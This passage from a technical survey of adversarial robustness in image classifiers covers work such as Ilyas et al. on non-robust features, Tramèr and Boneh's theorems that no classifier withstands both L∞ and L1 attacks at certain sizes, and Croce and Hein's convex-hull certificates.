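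Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the L∞ attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under their definition. In their example, the attacker takes an input of class +1 with x₀ = −1 and moves its weak feature from η to −η. Both features now indicate class −1, so +1 is no longer the more probable label. The theorem still holds, but it requires classes that overlap once the attacker has moved them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes lying that close together are too rare to appear in the benchmark test sets it examined, and concludes that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly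 accurate and perfectly robust. Useful non-robust features can therefore make a standard model vulnerable without making a robust model less accurate.

### Training on one kind of feature

To test whether real images contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images and trained new networks on them in the ordinary way. They made a "robust" dataset using a network trained against L2 changes of size 0.5. For each training image x, they adjusted another randomly chosen training image until the network's last hidden layer responded to both images in the same way, then gave the adjusted image x's label. Features that the robust network ignored came from the random image, so they had no systematic relation to the label. As a control, they made a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network. The figures are percentages of the original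 test images classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the data made ordinary training produce a partly robust network, though one far less robust than the network that supplied the features.

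Their other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for accuracy. They perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. Networks trained on it still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each class received the next class's label, compared with 10% for guessing.

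The next-class version is more informative than the random-label version. With random labels, a perturbation can introduce a slight correlation between a robust feature and the new label, and Goh showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that a model can get a small amount of test accuracy from this. With next-class labels, a picture that still looks like a cat always has the label of the following class, so a model that relied on robust features would predict the next class on normal test images. The trained network did this for only 16.2% of them. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset from an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% giving the next class.

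All these perturbations were bounded in L2 norm. The experiments therefore separate features by robustness to small L2 changes, and they don't show how robust the same features would be to L1 attacks.

### Adversarial training as a change of metric

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a Gaussian model in which L2 adversarial training changes how the classifier measures distance. Examples of class y come from N(yμ, Σ), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how spread out the data is in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. This amounts to measuring each change relative to the spread of the data in that direction, so a change of 0.1 counts for much more where the standard deviation is 0.1 than where it is 1. The attacker's budget is in plain L2 length, which treats all directions alike, so the attacker can exploit directions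 in which a change is short in L2 length but large relative to the spread.

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and two independent inputs have means y and 0.2y and variances 1 and 0.01. The second input is the better predictor because its mean is two standard deviations from zero rather than one, but an attacker can reverse the sign of its mean with a change of 0.4, compared with 2 for the first. Ordinary training gives the inputs weights of 1 and 20.

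Training against L2 attacks leaves the estimate of μ unchanged and replaces Σ by

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ goes to zero with the size of the attack. If λ = 10, the estimated variances in the example become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. The second input now has less than twice the weight of the first, down from 20 times. As 1/λ grows, Σᵣ approaches a multiple of the identity, and the classifier's metric approaches the attacker's.

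The proof covers small L2 attacks in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, and the relaxation becomes exact in high dimensions. The loss is the likelihood of the data under the fitted Gaussian rather than the error rate, so the worst perturbation pushes an example away from the centre of its own class, but not necessarily towards the other class. The result explains how the choice of norm affects the learned classifier, but not how much accuracy the classifier loses under a second norm.

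### The exchange in Distill

*Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019. One of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), describes adversarial examples constructed to contain no useful features of the target class. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the right answer. Standard L2 perturbations made against the first network also produced the intended wrong answer in a newly trained network 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for his perturbations. When he repeated the next-class experiment, training with standard L2 perturbations gave 33.2% accuracy on the original test images, and training with his gave 2.8%.

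He also showed that fragility can arise when the data have no fragile direction. His example uses images that are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white under L∞ changes of up to 0.9. He trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then altered its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data.

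Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing faults in the models would not remove them all. They added that models trained on their next-class data learned the non-robust association more than the robust one. That held for their L2 perturbations of size 0.5, but not in Nakkiran's run with standard L∞ perturbations of 8/255, where the new network gave the shifted answer on 40.4% of test images and the correct one on 23.7%. Which features a network learns from such data seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

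Goh objected that the definitions can classify a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as useful but non-robust. For example, if one input equals the label y and another is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the first input plus ten times the second has a usefulness of 0.995. An L2 attack of size 0.2 reduces this to about −1, although all the information about y is in the robust input. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow this but argued that the next-class experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part of such a mixture, so a network trained on the relabelled images would associate the useful part with the wrong class.

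Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, some non-robust function agrees with it on all the data, because a function can take any value at points that never occur. A statement about robust features must therefore specify the class of permitted functions as well as the perturbation set. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison between x₀ and the weak features, which concerns linear functions, because their values on the data determine their values on perturbed inputs.

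### Other ways of learning from the same images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful to learners other than ordinary classifiers. They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

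On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary supervised learning on the non-robust data reached 0.645 of its normal accuracy, while the matching method reached only 0.074 and the noise-removal method 0.141. On the robust data, the ratios were 0.880, 0.775 and 0.861, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one learning method than to real features. Their further tests suggest that other methods have shortcuts too. When they made non-robust CIFAR-10 data by attacking a network trained with the matching method, training on that data gave 60.0% accuracy with the matching method and 18.7% with supervised learning. The usefulness of a non-robust feature therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the feature's correlation with the label.

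They also retested the "robust" dataset with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. Accuracy was 18.9% under L2 changes of size 0.5, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with a single attack, and about 12% under L∞ changes of 4/255. The change of perturbation set could explain part of that drop, since the source network had trained against L2 changes of 0.5 and an L∞ change of 4/255 can have an L2 length of 0.87. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because when the source network had trained against L∞ attacks, supervised learning on the resulting dataset gave only 3.5% accuracy under L∞ attack, and the worst of the four learning methods gave 0.2%. A feature that is robust in one network need not be robust when another network learns its own version from the altered images.

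### Features that share directions inside a network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that their effects add up.

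They tested this in a small model that compresses 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the inputs sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability to L2 attacks rose with it, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through a proxy. They found that networks trained against stronger L2 attacks had activations that were easier to reconstruct from a few active features. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish superposition as the only cause of adversarial examples.

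Their account fits the relabelling experiment, because a perturbation could work by activating useful features that overlap with those of the target class. It also implies that part of the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data, as Nakkiran's black and white images do. Here too, the effect of an attack depends on the norm that limits it. In the small model, the inputs are the features, and a perturbation δ affects a given output through the sum of δᵢ times the overlap between feature i and that output's feature. The largest possible effect is therefore the attack size times the dual norm of the overlaps. If 20 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, an attack of size 0.5 on those inputs moves the target by up to 1.0 under an L∞ limit, 0.22 under L2 and 0.05 under L1.

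## Pairs of perturbations that no classifier can withstand together

Neither of the two simple classifiers for the strong-and-weak-feature data withstands both L∞ and L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that at certain attack sizes no other classifier does either, including one that checks whether x₀ and the weak features agree before choosing which to use. They also proved a slightly weaker result for L∞ changes paired with small rotations and translations.

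### Two attacks that produce the same inputs

Let S∞ contain all L∞ changes up to 2η, and let S₁ contain all L1 changes up to 2. The theorem states that every classifier f for this data has

½ [ R(f; S∞) + R(f; S₁) ] ≥ ½.

No classifier therefore beats guessing on average, so the two sets are mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof needs only one attack from each set, and neither depends on the classifier. The L∞ attack shifts every weak feature by −2yη, which gives the weak features the distribution they have in the opposite class. The L1 attack replaces x₀ with −x₀ and leaves the weak features unchanged.

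| Original class and attack | x₀ looks like class | Weak features look like class |
|---|---|---|
| +1, L∞ attack | +1 | −1 |
| −1, L1 attack | +1 | −1 |
| −1, L∞ attack | −1 | +1 |
| +1, L1 attack | −1 | +1 |

The top two rows describe exactly the same distribution of inputs, although the correct answers differ, and so do the bottom two. Let a be the probability that f answers +1 on inputs from the top two rows, and b the probability that it answers +1 on inputs from the bottom two. Then

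accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½a + ½(1 − b),

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½(1 − a) + ½b.

These add up to 1. Robust accuracy is measured against the worst perturbation in each set, so the two robust accuracies add up to at most 1, which proves the theorem. The same lower bound holds for union risk.

With p₀ = 0.95, for example, the classifier that uses x₀ alone correctly classifies 95% of examples under this L∞ attack and 5% under this L1 attack. Any increase in accuracy under one attack lowers accuracy under the other by the same amount.

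Tramèr and Boneh note that the argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, Lp with p below 2 and its dual Lq, because with enough weak features, x₀ is again harder to reverse than the weak features in one norm and easier in the other.

### Hiding the strong feature

Attackers can also rotate or translate an image instead of recolouring its pixels. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that these transformations make neural networks misclassify images, and that training on transformed images gives relatively little protection. Tramèr and Boneh's other theorem pairs such attacks with L∞ changes of up to 2η.

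For this theorem, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and draw x₀ from N(y, 1/α²), so it is no longer exactly +1 or −1. The weak features all have the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the information available to a classifier. A rotation or translation therefore matters only because it moves x₀. They model it as a permutation of the features that sends x₀ to one of N fixed positions. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. This model is an idealisation, since the pixels of a real image all move together.

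They prove that every classifier has an average risk of at least ½ − O(1/√N) against the two attacks. The last term is at most a constant divided by √N, so when x₀ can move to many positions, the bound is close to ½ and a classifier that almost always withstands one attack must almost always fail against the other.

The proof has to show that an attacker who only moves features can make x₀ appear to have the wrong sign. The attacker first swaps x₀ with the feature at one of the N positions, chosen at random. The result looks almost as if all the features were weak. With d = 200, α = 2 and y = +1, x₀ usually lies between 0 and 2, but so do about half of the weak features, because their standard deviation is 1. To detect the difference, a classifier would have to compare the input's probability under each of the two distributions. The ratio of these probabilities is an average of N terms, one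 for each possible position of x₀. The terms are nearly independent and each has mean 1, so their average typically differs from 1 by an amount of order 1/√N.

The same reasoning applies to an example whose x₀ comes from the wrong class. After the random swap, it too looks like a collection of weak features. The attacker can therefore reverse the swap as though x₀ had been wrong from the start. To do this, the attacker picks one of the N positions at random, giving more probability to those that would produce a plausible example of that kind, and swaps its content into x₀'s place. Usually this puts a weak feature with a value near −y where x₀ should be and leaves the real x₀ among the weak features.

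The attacked input now closely resembles one whose x₀ has the wrong sign and whose weak features are intact, whereas the L1 attack produced such an input exactly. The rest of the proof is the same, except that the distributions match only up to O(1/√N), so the two accuracies add up to at most 1 + O(1/√N). The last line of the published proof has a minus sign before the O(1/√N) term, but the theorem requires a plus.

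Tramèr and Boneh also estimated the bound for d ≥ 200, α = 2 and N = 49. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ has at most 8% error under the L∞ attack, and one that uses the sum of the weak features outside the 49 positions has at most 5% error under the spatial attack. But any single classifier has an average risk of at least about 42.5%. This last figure is a numerical estimate from 100,000 simulated samples, not a proved bound.

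### Random rotations and L∞ attacks

Images in practice are more often rotated by chance than by an attacker. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied whether accuracy under random rotations conflicts with L∞ robustness. They could not use the original data, because rotating its weak features leaves their distribution unchanged. Instead, they gave weak feature t a mean of 2cₜy/√d, where each cₜ is +1 or −1. A rotation moves the weak features round in a cycle while x₀ stays fixed at the centre. The signs cₜ come from a cyclic code, which makes any two rotated versions differ in many positions. They showed that the best classifier for unrotated data can have at least 97% accuracy on that data and at most 85% after a rotation.

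Let p be the probability that x₀ is correct, A the accuracy under L∞ attacks of up to 4/√d, and S the accuracy under random rotations. Their theorem amounts to

A + ((1 − p)/p)·S ≤ 1.

Every weak feature has mean 2/√d or −2/√d, so an attacker with this budget can turn the pattern into any other, including a rotated pattern from the opposite class. The argument that Tsipras and colleagues used for ordinary accuracy then applies to each rotation, and averaging over the rotations gives the theorem.

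This is a much weaker limit than mutual exclusion. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy under rotations could still have 94.8% accuracy under L∞ attack, and the classifier that uses only x₀ has 95% on both. The bound becomes A + S ≤ 1 only when p = ½, where x₀ carries no information and no classifier can do better than guessing against the L∞ attack, even if it ignores rotations. For larger p, a classifier with the maximum L∞ accuracy, A = p, can have at most accuracy p under rotations, so it loses whatever accuracy the weak features would have added. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* acknowledges a gap between the theory and the gradual tradeoff in the experiments.

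In those experiments, Kamath and colleagues trained networks with progressively larger random rotations. The networks' predictions became more stable under rotation, but their L∞ robustness fell. Adversarial training with progressively larger L∞ perturbations increased L∞ robustness but made predictions less stable under rotation. The pattern held on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for one architecture, as percentages of test images classified correctly. The L∞ limit is 8/255, and the rotations are random, up to 180 degrees either way.

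| Training | No change | L∞ attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotated images | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| L∞ adversarial | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| L∞ adversarial on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotated images, then both in growing steps | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

The network trained for both from the start did worse on each task than the network trained for that task alone. But increasing the rotation range and the L∞ budget in steps improved all three figures, so the training procedure must have caused part of the loss. Training for one kind after the other did not work, as a network trained first against L∞ attacks and then on rotated images ended with 0.0% accuracy under L∞ attack.

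Accuracy under rotation was nearly the same for the L∞-trained network (33.1%) as for the ordinary network (34.0%). This model therefore gives little evidence that L∞ training does harm compared with no defence, though it does show that it is hard for one network to match two networks that are each trained against one kind of perturbation.

A different conflict arises when the classifier must ignore shifts by design. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the margin of a linear classifier that is invariant to circular shifts can depend only on the average value of the inputs, because its weights must all be equal. Suppose that images of 1,024 pixels are zero except for one pixel, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. If the pixel's position is fixed, a classifier can put all its weight there, and every image is at an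 L2 distance of 1 from the boundary. With equal weights, that distance is only 1/32. The restriction on the classifier causes this loss, and a better classifier may well exist for the same data.

### Concentric spheres

Curved data can make L2 and L∞ robustness conflict, even without noise or a strong feature. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) consider two classes on concentric spheres and study their decision axis, the set of points equally far from the nearest point of each class. The decision axis generalises the largest-margin boundary to curved data, and it depends on the norm used to measure distance.

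Take spheres of radius 1 and 2 in 100 dimensions. In L2, the decision axis is the sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 away from both classes. In L∞, a ball is a cube. If a cube of half-width Δ rests on the north pole of the inner sphere, its upper corners touch the outer sphere when

99Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 4,

so Δ is 0.152. The centre of the cube is then on the L∞ decision axis, only 0.152 above the pole. A classifier with this axis as its boundary fails under an L2 change of just over 0.152, while the sphere of radius 1.5 withstands L2 changes of up to 0.5. In 10,000 dimensions, Δ falls to 0.017, and in general it shrinks like 1/√d.

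Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with an L∞ defence on such spheres and found that L2 robustness fell as the dimension rose. Schott and colleagues had found that a well-known L∞-trained MNIST network kept only 35% accuracy under L2 attack, and they called this overfitting to the L∞ metric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used their result to dispute this. On the geometric account, the network had learned the boundary it was trained to learn. Schott and colleagues' own models had similar weaknesses. One scored 80% under L2 attack and 8% under L∞, and another scored 39% under L2 and 77% under L∞.

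They also conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. Their example doesn't support this under their own definition of robustness, which is the size of the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The sphere of radius 1.5 withstands every L∞ change up to 0.05, because such a change has an L2 length of at most 0.5. No boundary can do better, since the inner sphere contains a point whose coordinates are all 0.1 and the outer sphere one whose coordinates are all 0.2. These points are 0.1 apart in L∞, so any boundary between them comes within 0.05 of one or the other. The sphere of radius 1.5 is therefore optimal in both norms, and a classifier that uses it withstands both kinds of attack. The loss of L2 robustness comes from using the L∞ decision axis.

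How much this matters for trained networks depends partly on how curved their decision boundaries are. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) relies on earlier experiments in which boundaries near the data were flat in almost all directions, and treats L2 and L∞ distances to the boundary as equal up to a constant factor. For a single flat boundary with weight vector w, that factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on how evenly the weights are spread. When two flat boundaries have different weights, one can therefore be closer in L2 while the other is closer in L∞.

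### How much the exclusion depends on the attack sizes

Tramèr and Boneh's proof that no classifier can withstand both L∞ and L1 perturbations depends on the exact attack sizes, the noise in the features, there being only one strong feature, and the label staying the same after an attack. Slightly changing some of these assumptions is enough to make it possible for a classifier to withstand both.

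With p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 4, the theorem requires an L∞ limit of 0.08. If the limit is only 0.02, the classifier that averages the weak features withstands both attacks. The L∞ attack moves the average from 0.04y to 0.02y, which is still two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so accuracy is 97.7%. The L1 attack barely affects this classifier, as before.

A slightly smaller L1 limit has the same effect. If the L1 limit falls from 2 to 1.9 while the L∞ limit stays at 0.08, an L∞ attack leaves x₀ within 0.08 of its original value. An L1 attack can't bring x₀ within 0.08 of the opposite value, because that would require a change of at least 1.92. A classifier can therefore use the sign of x₀ when x₀ is within 0.08 of +1 or −1, and the average of the weak features otherwise. When x₀ starts out correct, the L∞ attack can't cause an error, and the L1 attack can only make the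 classifier switch to the weak features, which such an attack barely affects. Its union accuracy is therefore about 95%, while at an L1 limit of 2 no classifier can exceed 50%. The change is abrupt because x₀ takes only two values, which makes tampering easy to detect. If x₀ were noisy, accuracy would fall more gradually as the limit rose.

Tramèr and Boneh give another case, in which the L∞ limit falls to 1.5η and the L1 limit rises to 3. With d ≥ 200, α = 2 and p₀ ≈ 0.977, they use the nonlinear classifier

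sign( 3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·Σxᵢ ).

The classifier uses only the sign of x₀, so changing x₀ can lower the score by at most 6, however large the change. They calculate a union risk of at most 35%, but their calculation assumes that the L1 attacker must use 2 of its budget to reverse x₀, when just over 1 is enough to reverse its sign. If the attacker uses the rest of the budget on the weak features, the risk is about 37.5% at d = 200 and falls to about 32% as d grows. The classifier still does much better than guessing, but an affine attack, which combines scaled-down perturbations of both kinds, reduces every classifier to guessing at these limits.

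### A second strong feature and correlated noise

Suppose the data contain another strong feature that is also correct 95% of the time, independently of x₀. A classifier could answer +1 if both strong features are positive, −1 if both are negative, and otherwise follow the average of the weak features. Both strong features are correct in 0.95², or 90.25%, of examples. On these, an L∞ attack of size 0.08 can't reverse either strong feature. An L1 attack of size 2 can make one of them negative when the label is +1, but making both negative would require a larger attack. If the strong features disagree, the weak features still give the right answer almost every time. This classifier's union accuracy is therefore about 90%, whereas no classifier can exceed 50% on the original data at the same attack sizes.

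With an L1 limit of 4, again no classifier can withstand both perturbations, because the attacker can replace both strong features with their negatives. With k strong features, this result requires a limit of 2k, which is enough to reverse all of them at once.

The proof doesn't require the weak features to be independent of one another, only that their noise has the same distribution in both classes and doesn't depend on whether x₀ is correct. Correlation does make the weak features less informative together, however. If the noise in every pair of weak features has a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of their average rises from 0.01 to about 0.1, and the sign of the average is correct only about 65% of the time. The two attacks are still mutually exclusive, but the conflict reduces accuracy less, because a classifier that depends on the weak features was not very accurate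 to begin with.

### When a perturbation changes the true label

The last premise is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose every input has one true label, and no perturbation in either set changes it. Then the rule that assigns the true labels is a classifier with zero risk against both sets. Two sets can therefore be mutually exclusive only if some perturbations change the true label or if the label is uncertain given the input.

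In the proof's artificial data, this happens when an input has a positive x₀ and negative weak features. Such an input counts as class +1 if the L∞ attack produced it and as class −1 if the L1 attack did. With p₀ = 0.95 and α = 4, an unperturbed input of this kind would almost certainly belong to class −1, because the weak features together are much stronger evidence than x₀. The L∞ attack has therefore usually changed the most probable label. Stutz and colleagues raised this objection to the theorem on accuracy and robustness. If perturbations preserve the label, a robust classifier exists, though it may be hard to learn.

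A norm ball around a real image can also contain images with a different true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of error. A sensitivity-based adversarial example is a small change that alters the model's answer and is assumed to preserve the true label. An invariance-based adversarial example is a small change that alters the true label but not the model's answer. Training a model to be robust within a norm ball reduces sensitivity errors, but it can create invariance errors if the ball is too large.

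The problem arises because norms don't measure similarity as people see it. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size leaves the bird recognisable. For an input x, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. A model robust only up to ε\* may still fail on larger changes that people would ignore, but a model robust beyond ε\* must misclassify the input whose label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, giving each input the label of its nearest labelled example would always be correct.

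They tested this on MNIST by looking for small changes that turn one digit into another. Their algorithm takes training images of other classes, rotates and shifts them slightly, and finds the one closest to the original digit. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the people labelling the result agreed on a new label. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of 100 digits. With a limit of 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88%.

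One network they tested was proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any L∞ change up to 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. More robust models disagreed with people more often, and even models trained to resist L∞ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones.

This affects how to interpret robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiments use an L∞ limit of 0.3, and their L∞ specialist reached 91.4% under attack. Judging by the 21% success rate, a classifier that labeled every image as people do would score at most about 79% on this test, because the usual measure counts a changed label as an error even when the digit has changed.

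## What robustness to several perturbation sets at once requires

No classifier is robust to both L∞ and L1 perturbations of the sizes in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem. A single classifier can often be robust to both when the perturbations are smaller. For linear classifiers, the dual norm of the weights determines exactly how much a perturbation of a given size can reduce the margin.

### The larger of two penalties

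Suppose an attacker may make any L1 change up to ε₁ or any L∞ change up to ε∞. Against a linear classifier with weights w, the best L1 change lowers the margin by ε₁‖w‖∞ and the best L∞ change lowers it by ε∞‖w‖₁. The attacker picks whichever does more damage, so the margin lost to the union is

max( ε₁‖w‖∞, ε∞‖w‖₁ ).

Neither amount depends on the example, so the same type of attack is stronger on every input. The union risk of a linear classifier therefore equals the larger of its two robust risks, which is the lowest value the union risk could have.

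In an example with ε₁ = 1, ε∞ = 0.1 and 100 inputs, k of the inputs have weight 1/√k and the rest have weight zero. The L2 norm of the weights is then 1 for every k, the L1 norm is √k and the L∞ norm is 1/√k.

| k | Lost to the L∞ attack | Lost to the L1 attack | Lost to the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
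| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The best choice is k = 10, and uneven weights with the same ℓ₂ norm do no better. The product of the two penalties is ε₁ε∞‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, which is at least ε₁ε∞‖w‖₂². The larger penalty is therefore at least √(ε₁ε∞)‖w‖₂, which is 0.316 here.

With a clean margin of 0.5, each extreme still fails against one of the attacks, but any k from 5 to 24 withstands both. This assumes that the clean margin stays at 0.5 however the weights are spread, which depends on the data. If ten inputs each equal 0.2y and the rest are zero, putting equal weight on those ten gives a margin of 0.632, and either attack removes half of it. If a single input equals y and the rest are zero, as in the earlier example, the L1 attack removes the whole margin for every k. If all 100 inputs equal 0.1y, the margin is 0.1√k and the L∞ attack removes all of it.

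The strong-and-weak-feature data behave like these last two cases at the theorem's attack sizes. Suppose x₀ = y and every weak feature equals its mean, ηy. If a classifier gives x₀ a weight w₀ and the weak features a total weight W, with no negative weights, its clean margin is w₀ + ηW. An L1 attack of size 2 removes at least 2w₀, so the margin stays positive only if ηW is larger than w₀. An L∞ attack of size 2η removes 2ηw₀ + 2ηW, so the margin stays positive only if w₀ is larger than ηW. No weights satisfy both conditions.

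### From the union to its convex hull

A linear classifier that is robust to two perturbation sets is also robust to every perturbation in the convex hull of their union, which is the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, start from the fact that the classifier's decision boundary is flat. If the L1 and L∞ balls around an input both lie on the correct side of it, so does every line segment from a point in one ball to a point in the other. These segments fill the convex hull.

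The extra region is large in L2. In the example, the shortest L2 change outside the union moves one input by just over 0.1 and each of the other 99 by about 0.009. Its length is 0.135, so a guarantee for the union alone covers all L2 changes only up to that length. The hull contains every L2 change up to √(ε₁ε∞) = 0.316. The same number appears in the table because a linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 needs a margin of at least 0.316 to withstand the union, and its margin is the L2 distance to the boundary.

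If every example of class y sits at yμ for some fixed vector μ, a linear classifier can withstand both attacks exactly when μ lies outside the hull. The single informative input puts μ at a corner of the L1 ball, and the hundred inputs of 0.1 put it at a corner of the L∞ ball, so in both cases μ is in the hull. Ten inputs of 0.2 put μ outside the hull.

Croce and Hein give the size of the largest Lp ball inside the hull for every p between 1 and infinity. Provided that neither of the original balls contains the other, its radius is

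ε₁ / ( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q )^(1/q),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If ε₁ is a whole multiple of ε∞, α is zero and the radius simplifies to ε₁^(1/p) · ε∞^(1 − 1/p). In the example this is 0.46 for p = 1.5 and 0.18 for p = 4.

The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. For the union alone, the corresponding radius is

( ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1) )^(1/p),

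which shrinks towards ε∞ as d grows. For L2 changes, the hull has the greatest advantage when ε₁/ε∞ is √d, and its radius is then about d^(1/4)/√2 times that of the union. The factor is 3.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 5.3 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image.

At the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L∞, the union of the two perturbation sets contains all L2 changes of size up to 0.22, less than half the usual limit of 0.5. Their convex hull contains all L2 changes of size up to 0.61. A linear classifier that withstood both the L1 and L∞ attacks would also withstand every change in the hull, so it would withstand the usual L2 attack without being trained against it.

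Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, conjecture that something close to this holds for neural networks. They started with a network trained against L∞ attacks, which had 59.8% accuracy under L2 attack, and trained it on only L1 and L∞ attacks for three more passes through the data. Its accuracy under L2 attack rose to 68.1%, while four methods that also trained on L2 attacks reached between 67.0% and 68.4%. This result fits the conjecture but doesn't test it closely, because they also found that training against L1 attacks alone gives good accuracy under L2 attack.

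### Certificates for networks made of linear pieces

The hull argument can also be exact for a neural network if the changes are small enough. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Croce and Hein use this structure to certify that no small change alters the network's answer for a given image.

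For an input x, they compute the distance to every side of its region and to every flat boundary where, by the region's linear formula, another class would overtake the correct one. Each distance is the absolute value of the relevant linear function at x divided by the dual norm of its weights. Let ρ₁ be the smallest of these distances in L1 and ρ∞ the smallest in L∞. The L1 ball of radius ρ₁ and the L∞ ball of radius ρ∞ around x then both lie on the same side of each flat surface, so their hull does too. Replacing ε₁ and ε∞ with ρ₁ and ρ∞ in the hull formula gives, for every p ≥ 1, an Lp radius within which the network's answer can't change.

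The certificate is conservative because it never extends past the edge of the region, even if the network's answer is still correct beyond it. To make it useful, Croce and Hein add a training penalty, MMR-Universal, which pushes the nearest surfaces away from each training image in both L1 and L∞ distance. The penalty has no separate term for L2 or any other norm.

They compared small convolutional networks trained with this penalty to networks trained adversarially on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. The figures are error rates in percent. Those under attack are for the union of the three balls and come from 1,000 test images.

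| Data and training | No attack | Attacks that succeeded | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.8 | 4.9 | 100 |
| MNIST, MMR-Universal | 3.0 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 35.4 | 57.1 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal | 47.0 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

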